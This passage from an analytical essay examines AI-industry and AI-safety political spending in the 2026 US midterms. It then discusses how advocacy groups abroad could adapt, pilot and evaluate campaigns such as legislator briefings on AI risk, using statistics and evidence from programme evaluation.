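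By late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats in the autumn. The main exception was South Carolina, where super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million in the final weeks on Darline Graham, a Republican senator. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

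### What the Bores primary showed

Micah Lasher won the June primary in Manhattan with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Leading the Future had kept its main target out of Congress, but Lasher had co-sponsored the same state AI law and promised to pursue the same agenda there. On election night he said he wouldn't take his cues from either company.

The money's effect on the vote is hard to isolate. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, notes that people expected Lasher to win and that former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him. Rogelberg puts spending for Bores at $19 million, which includes spending by Public First and other groups favouring AI safety.

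Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which helped pass state AI laws, argued to Axios that the attacks had backfired (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). He said Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks may have backfired, but Bores also had $19 million behind him, which could explain his rise without any backlash.

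The attack had clearer costs for Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation after employees protested, and the fund's only named Democratic donor later said he wouldn't give again. The fund thus probably lost more in donations than the $8 million it spent on the attack. Other politicians don't seem to have been frightened either. On the same day as the New York vote, Doug Fiefia won a Republican primary for Utah's state senate after criticising AI super PACs and resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill.

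### Why the win rates can't be compared

Leading the Future's 85% looks much better than Public First's 59%. But a fund can win most of its races without changing a single vote, if it picks the right ones. Suppose that safe candidates win 97% of the time and close races are coin tosses. Two funds with no influence at all could then expect these results:

- 40 safe candidates and 8 in close races: 40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5 = 42.8 wins out of 48
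- 5 safe candidates and 12 in close races: 5 × 0.97 + 12 × 0.5 = 10.85 wins out of 17

The splits are invented, but the totals are close to the two networks' actual results. The gap in their win rates therefore need not reflect any difference in skill or in the popularity of their causes.

Fairshake's 2026 record is a real example of the same problem. Its spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races, or 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counted the races slightly differently and separated them by how close they were. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

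November results also don't show what happened in primaries. Public First spent more than $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly won her primary in March. If the money made a difference, it was in that primary, but she counts the same in the tally as a candidate who faced no serious opponent all year. The win rate also depends on when it is calculated. According to an article that the Office of Representative Lieu republished after the June primaries, Public First had won ten of eleven races.

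A fairer measure would compare each fund's wins with the number forecasters expected before it started spending. If Fairshake had even odds in each of its 18 competitive races, the expected number of wins would be nine, and it won ten. Chance alone would often move the total by two in either direction, so only a very large effect would be detectable in so few races. Vote shares contain more information than wins, so a researcher could compare each funded candidate's share with those of similar candidates from the same party who received no such funding.

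Even that comparison could mislead, because funds choose candidates for reasons that also affect how well those candidates do. The most convincing evidence would come from a fund that listed twenty equally close races and spent money in ten of them, chosen at random. Donors are unlikely to leave the choice to chance when the opponent is as important as Bores. In smaller campaigns, a fund could randomly choose which towns see its online ads.

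None of these measures would show whether the money changed policy, which is the donors' goal. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the votes on AI bills of funded and unfunded members of the same party from similar districts. Early signs for Leading the Future are poor. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after accepting its help, and Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat it had praised for fighting MAGA, called for federal guardrails.

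Leading the Future has an easier task than Public First because it can succeed by blocking bills, while Public First has to get them passed. If the same number of each group's allies won election, Leading the Future would benefit more.

### Did the method fail because voters cared about AI?

One explanation for the disappointing results is that Fairshake's method suits issues that voters ignore. Few people in 2024 had a strong opinion about digital tokens, so a candidate lost nothing by pleasing the crypto industry. By November 2026, many voters had strong opinions about AI, especially about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A politician who accepted AI money therefore risked losing more votes than the ads could win.

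If this were the main reason, AI money should have done worse than other money spent on the same party's candidates. Any such difference is hard to see in the general election, because nearly all Republicans in close races lost. Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine in the Senate, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculated from official filings how much of each group's general-election money had backed winners.

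| Spender | Share on the winning side |
|---|---|
| Three of the largest Republican funds | 3–4% |
| Two of the largest Democratic funds | 91% and 100% |
| Defend American Jobs, Fairshake's Republican affiliate | 22% |

The crypto affiliate did better than the ordinary Republican funds, but most of its 22% probably came from one race in Nebraska. Fairshake's network spent $13.5 million there, and its candidate held on. South Carolina doesn't stand out either. Democrats also took a Senate seat in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000.

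Fairshake's other losses are also consistent with the swing toward Democrats. Crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Fairshake backed candidates in both parties, but its spending heavily favored Republicans. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that it spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats, and $36 million opposing Democrats. A fund that divides its money this way has little protection when Democrats win across the country.

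A swing between parties can't explain the results of primaries, where candidates from the same party compete. Brown (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that the two industries spent that money in March and mostly lost. Over the whole year, however, 64% of the money crypto groups spent on competitive primaries ($30.8 million of $48.5 million) backed winners, compared with 54% of outside money in all primaries. The method seems to have kept working fairly well in contests that few people follow, as the attention theory predicts for crypto.

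For AI, the evidence from the one heavily contested primary is ambiguous. Lasher and Bores agreed on regulation, so voters who cared about it had little reason to prefer either. It is also unclear whether many did. In a survey that Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other.

The behaviour of the funds and politicians is better evidence for the attention theory. Both networks largely withdrew from close races in the autumn, and Sledge's sources thought this was because the industry had realised how unpopular it was. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Winners such as Donalds also felt free to disagree with their backers. Crypto's influence had also weakened before the election, since the Senate blocked the industry's main bill, the Clarity Act, in September. CNA's *Crypto’s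 midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* blames Democratic opposition for that defeat.

The national swing therefore probably explains most of the losses in November, and public attention better explains why people stopped fearing the threat. An election without a large swing would be a much better test of the attention theory. The theory would be considerably stronger if candidates with AI industry money did worse in that election than similar candidates without it.

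The swing also makes it hard to tell how much Public First's spending helped its candidates. The group outspent its rival and took the more popular side of the argument. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) attributes Democrats' victories partly to anger at technology companies. Manny Rutinel, one of Public First's winning candidates, made his work on Colorado's AI law central to his campaign, but he unseated a Republican in a year when Democrats did that all over the country.

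### How much of the method election law allows elsewhere

The American version of this strategy depends on a legal right that few other democracies grant. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) traces that right to *Citizens United*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision that let companies spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups by September 2026.

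| | Spending by outside groups | Can they buy television ads? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No limit if independent of candidates | Yes |
| Britain | £700 for or against one candidate during the campaign; under £1 million nationally in the year before a general election | No |
| Canada | About C$5,000 in one district and C$600,000 nationally during the 2025 campaign | Yes, within the limits |
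| France | Companies and associations can't fund a candidate's campaign | No |
| Germany | No general limit, but ads for a party can count as donations to it | No |

In Britain, a group that wanted to punish one MP the way Leading the Future punished Bores could spend at most £700, which might pay for some leaflets. Spending up to the Canadian limit would pay for a modest run of online ads. France also bans paid election advertising in the press and broadcast media for about six months before a vote. Large donors could do most in Germany, where companies and individuals may give a party unlimited amounts. But the party must promptly report any donation above €35,000 for publication, so voters would soon know about it.

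Advocates cannot easily use online advertising to get around these rules in France or Germany, because Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the European Union in October 2025, when new transparency rules took effect.

The method would also have fewer targets in Britain, Canada and Germany. Fairshake did best in primaries, but parties in these countries normally let their own members or delegates choose candidates for parliament. Party discipline also makes frightening a single legislator less useful, and party leaders worry more about losing voters than about an outside group's leaflets.

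Campaigners in these countries can still use the cheaper parts of the method, such as publishing a scorecard of how legislators voted on AI or promising public support to those who take a risk. In Britain, though, the cost of a scorecard counts towards the national spending limit if a reasonable person would think it was meant to influence how people vote.

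## Deciding how much to change, testing it and judging the result

A British group that publishes a scorecard of MPs' votes on AI keeps only one part of the American election strategy. Any group that borrows a strategy has four options for how much of it to keep.

| Option | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Every condition the strategy needs also holds in the receiving setting | New York taking over most of California's definitions |
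| Adapt | The mechanism should still work, but some details don't fit | PauseAI Germany asking professors to support red lines instead of a pause |
| Combine | One strategy suits the early links in the chain and another suits the later ones | A Canadian group briefing legislators as ControlAI does and advising ministers' staff as CeSIA does |
| Start afresh | The mechanism depends on something that is missing, and the campaign can't supply it | A British group that wants to influence candidates but may spend only £700 on each |

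A group that has mapped the strategy's links and conditions has most of what it needs to decide how much to change. Adapting is often the sensible default, but more change isn't always safer. *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts*, a review of advice to health researchers, notes growing evidence that adapted programmes do better than unchanged ones, but also that some heavily adapted programmes failed.

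### The ADAPT guidance, step by step

Health researchers often move a programme from one country or group of patients to another. *Adapting interventions to new contexts* (Moore, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) sets out guidance for doing this, known as ADAPT. It is based on earlier guidance, interviews and a three-round survey designed to bring experts to agreement. ADAPT therefore records what experienced people agree on, and Moore, Campbell and colleagues call it a starting point.

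The first recommended step is to form a team that includes people who know the original programme and people who know the new place. The original developers can help, but they may have fixed ideas about how to run the programme and an interest in seeing it spread. A group borrowing ControlAI's briefings should ask ControlAI to share its scripts and the mistakes it made, but have somebody else judge whether the new version worked.

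The team then goes through four steps:

1. Define the problem, choose a programme and check how well it fits the new setting.
2. Plan the changes and make them.
3. Run a pilot, and a fuller evaluation if the uncertainty justifies one.
4. Put the programme into routine use and keep checking it.

Step one includes asking whether the programme worked the first time. An American programme for families, for example, did well in early studies, but independent evaluations did not find the same results. One critic blamed flexible data analysis in the original studies rather than differences between the settings.

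The team also compares the two settings, looking only for differences that affect the mechanism. A programme to prevent smoking in English and Welsh schools had problems in Scotland, where smoking had become much less common by then. Colombia may be a better match if many of its pupils smoke, even though it looks far more foreign. Similarly, a country with a Westminster-style parliament could be a poor place for ControlAI's briefings if its legislators have already attended several.

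In step two, which matters most for campaigners, the team keeps the parts that cause the effect and changes whatever else gets in the way. When researchers brought an American nutrition programme to British nurseries, they made two changes that weren't meant to alter how it worked. They renamed its "self-assessment" forms "review and reflect", because the old name reminded staff of government inspectors, and they cut the number of goals, because the nurseries were short of staff.

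This requires knowing which parts cause the effect. Moore and colleagues warn that some transfers fail because the borrowers reproduced only surface features. Before two researchers tried to bring an Italian drug recovery programme to Scotland, they studied it in Italy to work out why it helped people. For ControlAI's British briefings, a reasonable guess would be:

| Part | What it probably does | What a group could change |
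|---|---|---|
| Warning signed by eminent scientists | Spares the speaker from having to prove the risk alone | Which names to mention first |
| Private meeting with time for basic questions | Lets legislators admit what they don't know | Length, language and place |
| Public list of supporters | Makes signing safer for the next person | Layout, or a joint letter in place of a web page |
| Reference to Labour's promise | Turns signing into a request to keep a promise | The promise it refers to |

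Nobody has tested these parts separately. But if a German group kept its supporters' names secret because members of the Bundestag disliked signing individually, it would probably remove the reason early signatures in Britain led to later ones. The British conversion rate would then be a very poor guide to the German group's results. When changes affect the mechanism, Moore and colleagues recommend also using guidance for developing new programmes.

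In step three, the team bases the size of the test on how much doubt it has, and records any changes it makes as it goes. One team running a programme for people with impaired mobility met monthly to agree on such changes. Campaigners need to keep a similar record. ControlAI says it improves its briefing every week, so two groups using "the British briefing" may have different versions.

**Step four** covers staffing, money and long-term monitoring. Ten years after a trial of an exercise scheme in Wales, routine data showed that the gap in participation between richer and poorer people had grown. The equivalent for a campaign would be to check whether a law is still enforced years after it passed.

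The first two steps and a small pilot suit advocacy well because they mostly require information and judgement. A full evaluation assumes a controlled programme, in which staff give much the same help to many people and nobody is trying to stop them. A campaign may get only one vote on one bill, against opponents who change their tactics whenever the campaign changes its own.

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), the political scientists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt called the tools for evaluating services "almost wholly unhelpful" for advocacy. They pointed out that flooding Congress with phone calls used to work but became nearly useless once everyone did it. They also doubted that advocates can realistically test something in one place and then scale it up.

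Their argument is strong for the last steps of a campaign, such as a government's decision, which may happen only once. It is weaker for the first steps, because a group that briefs legislators does so dozens of times and can count the results.

### How much results vary between settings

No one has measured how well campaign results carry over from one country to another. The closest evidence comes from development economics. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations*, examined how closely the results of studies of the same type of programme agree. The data covered 635 papers, 15,024 estimates and 20 types of programme, including school meals, deworming and small loans.

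Collins reports in *Generalisability* that using one study to predict whether a similar programme would have a positive or negative effect elsewhere gave the right answer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Simple predictions of the size of the effect were typically wrong by about 249%. If a study suggested that a programme would raise school enrolment by 10 percentage points, that would be an error of about 25 points.

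That percentage is large partly because many programmes have small average effects, so even a modest error is large by comparison. Other measures from the same project are lower. Vivalt's *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, which summarises an early version, reports a median gap of a little under 50% between a study's result and the average for its type of intervention, and a mean gap of about 80%. On any of these measures, the original result is a poor guide to the size of the next one.

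Some programmes travelled much better than others. In slides on the same research, Vivalt (2019) listed three results whose direction one could predict at least 90% of the time:

- bed nets reducing malaria
- payments to families, on conditions such as school attendance, raising enrolment
- text-message reminders improving attendance

For small loans and financial training, most predictions were only slightly better than a coin toss. A bed net works much the same way wherever there are malarial mosquitoes, while a small loan helps only if the borrower can find customers. Campaigns are probably more like the loans, because they depend on what many other people do.

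Programmes run by governments also had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after Vivalt allowed for sample size. Campaigners could see a similar drop when they move from a pilot led by their best speaker to briefings given by newly trained staff.

These findings can't forecast how a political campaign will do, because the studies didn't cover campaigns and development programmes rarely face organised opponents. Campaigns in different countries also affect each other. ControlAI says that lawmakers' support in one country makes it slightly easier to win support in another, because its staff could start in Canada by mentioning dozens of British supporters. Opponents can learn from earlier campaigns too. Vivalt's numbers are a reason to run a pilot before hiring ten people, and not to assume that the British rate will hold.

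### An illustrative pilot with 20 legislators

Suppose a group in another country plans its campaign around the British conversion rate of 48.5%. It briefs 20 legislators who aren't already supporters and gives each six weeks to sign. Four of them (20%) do, and the group has to judge whether chance alone could explain the shortfall.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The exact version, which suits small samples, finds the two ends as follows:

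- Lower end: the true rate at which four or more of 20 would sign only 2.5% of the time, which is about 6%.
- Upper end: the true rate at which four or fewer of 20 would sign only 2.5% of the time, which is about 44%.

The British rate is above this range, so it probably doesn't hold in the new country. If it did, four or fewer legislators would sign in less than 1% of pilots. But the range includes one in three, the rate García Martínez achieved early in the British campaign. At that rate, a result this low would occur about 15% of the time, so the group can't conclude that its briefings work less well than the first British ones did.

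It should still change its plans. To win 40 supporters, it would need about 83 briefings at the British rate but 200 at a rate of 20%. If the parliament has 300 members and one in nine agrees to meet, as in Britain, the group will get only about 33 briefings:

- At 48.5%: 33 × 0.485 = 16 supporters
- At 20%: 33 × 0.20 = about 7 supporters

If ten of the 20 had signed, the interval would run from about 27% to 73%, which includes both the overall British rate and one in three. The group would have a good reason to continue, but it couldn't claim to have matched the British result. It would need roughly 80 briefings for an 80% chance of telling those two rates apart.

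These calculations assume that the legislators decide independently and resemble the ones the group will brief later. If four members of one party sign together because their leader told them to, the group has observed only one decision. If the group starts with the legislators who seem friendliest, its success rate will probably fall afterwards.

### Would they have signed anyway?

A conversion rate doesn't show how many legislators changed their minds because of a briefing. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested for that effect in four randomised experiments in two American state legislatures.

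The experiment most like ControlAI's work concerned 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans met randomly chosen legislators and explained some of the bills to them. Legislators publicly backed 13.5% of the bills he had been assigned to explain, compared with 16.3% of the bills they got no briefing on. He seems to have caused no endorsements, though someone who looked only at his meetings could have credited him with 13.

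A member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information, and they backed 26.7% of the bills. Much of this difference came from which bills he happened to explain. After adjusting for that, his estimated effect was about four percentage points.

In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges sent information about education funding and asked legislators to support it on Twitter. Hardly any legislators did, whether or not they had been sent the information.

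The results are a poor guide to the size of ControlAI's effect, because aid to veterans was a familiar subject. According to lgonza, when ControlAI started, the American Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Few British politicians would have signed one without being asked. But by 2026 some had signed without a briefing, so a new campaign can't assume that its meetings caused every signature that followed them.

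A group could cheaply test whether briefing legislators makes them more likely to sign a statement. Suppose 40 legislators agree to meet. The group briefs 20 of them, chosen at random, straight away and schedules the other 20 for seven weeks later. It emails the statement to all 40 on the same day and compares the signatures after six weeks. If ten of the first 20 have signed and only one of the others has, the briefings almost certainly helped. If four of the first 20 and three of the others have signed, an email alone might do nearly as well.

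The staff member got a better result, perhaps because legislators are more cautious with a campaigner. This also suggests asking a parliamentary research service or a cross-party committee to host the briefing.

### What to measure at each stage

Even a rate that matched Britain's would be of little use if signatures didn't influence the people who decide. If the group in the example went on to collect 100 signatures, all from backbenchers in a country where coalition leaders agree on every bill in advance, the leaders could ignore them. Similarly, 130 countries support binding rules on autonomous weapons, but there is still no treaty.

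Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement*, note that many studies look at lobbying's effect on individual legislators, but few connect that effect to what finally happens to bills. The group should therefore record what each supporter can do, such as vote in a committee, propose an amendment or call a minister.

| Stage | What to measure | What not to count |
|---|---|---|
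| Access | Share of the people who can make or block the decision who have agreed to meet | Repeat meetings with friends of the campaign |
| Support | Share of briefed non-supporters who sign, compared with similar people not yet briefed | People who already agreed |
| Action | Amendments, questions, speeches and votes, especially against the party line | Likes and photographs |
| Adopted text | New wording in a law or official rule, and whether it binds anyone | Phrases officials were already using |
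| Enforcement | Inspections, penalties and changes in what developers do | The signing ceremony |

A group may have nothing to enter in the last two rows for years. That is normal, but its reports to donors should show those rows as empty instead of listing more meetings to fill the space.

Early successes can also do harm. Teles and Schmitt warn in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a modest law may persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem, exhaust a campaign's supporters or alert its opponents. The law may also not last. Later changes gradually undid the American tax reform of 1986, which had looked like a triumph, while airline deregulation survived strong initial opposition. A campaign that wins a law should check it again after the next change of government.

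### Checking a claim of credit

Two American campaigns show why credit can't be judged from results alone. Supporters of health care reform spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and local organising, and Congress passed a law in 2010. Supporters of a law to limit carbon emissions did much the same for over a decade, with help from a former vice president and many large companies, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference in outcome might have been mainly luck.

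Anyone studying only the health campaign could easily have credited its methods. Several checks make this mistake less likely:

- Dates: ask officials when they began work, the same check that would help with Burnham's G20 plan.
- Wording: look for unusual phrases that appear in the campaign's draft and the final text but in no earlier source.
- People: have an outsider ask officials, and some opponents, what led to the decision before mentioning the campaign.
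- Similar places: see whether a comparable country without such a campaign made the same decision.
- Other claimants: ask allied groups what they think they contributed. If five groups each claim most of the credit, at least four are wrong.

Suppose a minister announces a duty to report AI incidents four months after an advocacy group's first briefing. If the ministry had already published a consultation on this and a neighbouring country announced the same duty that week, the group probably contributed little. It has a much stronger claim to influence if the rule includes an odd exception that the group invented, and an official mentions its memo unprompted. Even then, the group may have influenced only the exception.

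Teles and Schmitt would rather have funders judge an organisation over many years than try to assign credit for each result. They suggest looking at how well it reads political changes and adapts to them. This makes sense for a large foundation that supports dozens of groups and can accept many failures. It is less helpful to a small group deciding what to do next month, and a funder who relies on it too heavily may reward reputation. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes a more structured alternative, in which funders check nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing.

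### Setting rules for stopping

Before the pilot, a group should write down its rules for stopping, because people tend to discount bad news. In an interview that accompanies Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Eva Vivalt’s research suggests social science findings don’t generalize*, Vivalt described research she did with Aidan Coville of the World Bank. They found that policymakers readily accept evidence that a programme works better than they expected, but resist evidence that it works worse. In Vivalt's example, someone who expects a gain of three percentage points accepts five when shown evidence of five, but settles on two when shown evidence of one.

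Asking ten or so people to predict the result also helps. Vivalt found that individual researchers' predictions were often far off, but their average was quite accurate. Writing the predictions down also makes it harder to claim afterwards that everyone expected four signatures out of 20.

The group in the example could adopt a rule that if four or fewer of 20 legislators sign, it will pause, ask some of the others why they didn't, change one thing and brief 20 more. If four or fewer sign again, it will stop. The table shows how often the rule would apply if the change made no difference.

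| True conversion rate | Chance of pausing after the first 20 | Chance of stopping after the second 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 92% |
| One in three | 15% | 2% |
| 48.5% | Under 1% | Almost none |

The rule would stop most failing campaigns but rarely one that worked as well as the early British briefings. A group that would accept a lower rate should set a lower threshold.

Other rules don't need statistics:

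- Stop at once if a local partner or an official gives good reason to think the campaign is damaging other people's access.
- Move staff to another tactic if, after a year, nobody who can make or block the decision has asked for a second conversation.
- Review the whole plan if it loses a condition it depended on, such as a friendly minister or a promise in the government's programme.
- Set a spending limit that the group can raise only with the agreement of someone outside the project.

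ADAPT includes a good example of stopping in time. A British team adapted an Australian weight programme for fathers and their children, but in the pilot the team struggled to recruit families and find skilled people to run the sessions. It decided not to go ahead without further changes.

Teles and Schmitt point out that a cause can lie dormant for decades and then advance suddenly, so a strict rule for when to stop might end a campaign just before its chance came. Groups can reduce this risk by applying the rule to a tactic instead of the whole cause. A group that stopped its briefings, for example, could still pay one person to follow the issue, keep a draft bill up to date and stay in touch with supporters.

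### Common failures and their early signs

Stone (2003) distinguishes successful policy transfers from uninformed, incomplete and inappropriate ones. Campaigns can fail in all three ways, and four mistakes deserve particular attention.

A group can copy the visible parts of a campaign, such as the web page and the list of signatures, but leave out the follow-up emails and the work on amendments. An early sign is a plan full of activities in which nobody can explain why a particular step is there or who is supposed to act on the result. The best remedy is to talk to the people who did the original work, including those who have since left.

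**Choosing a country because staff happen to be there.** The group makes this mistake if it picks a country before comparing it with any other. To check, it can ask whether it would hire someone there today if it had nobody in the country. Having a good person already there is an advantage, as Samuel Buteau's work for ControlAI in Canada suggests, but it should be only one factor in the comparison.

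The usual sign that a group is counting meetings as influence is a report in which meetings increase every quarter while the number of amendments, votes or policy changes stays flat. The lack of progress is harder to miss if each report starts with the latest stage the campaign has reached. The group should also ask what its next 20 meetings could achieve that the last 20 didn't.

**Losing the trust of a few key officials** is the hardest failure to spot, because officials seldom complain. They take longer to reply, send a junior colleague or stop asking questions, and the group starts to learn about consultations from the public website. One slow reply is no cause for concern, but if two or three officials change in the same way, the group has reason to ask a trusted intermediary what went wrong.

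A pilot can't protect a group against this when only three advisers matter. If all three turn the group down, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still runs from 0% to about 71%. The group would have learned little and have nobody left to approach. It would do better to rehearse with former officials, who can explain what annoyed them.
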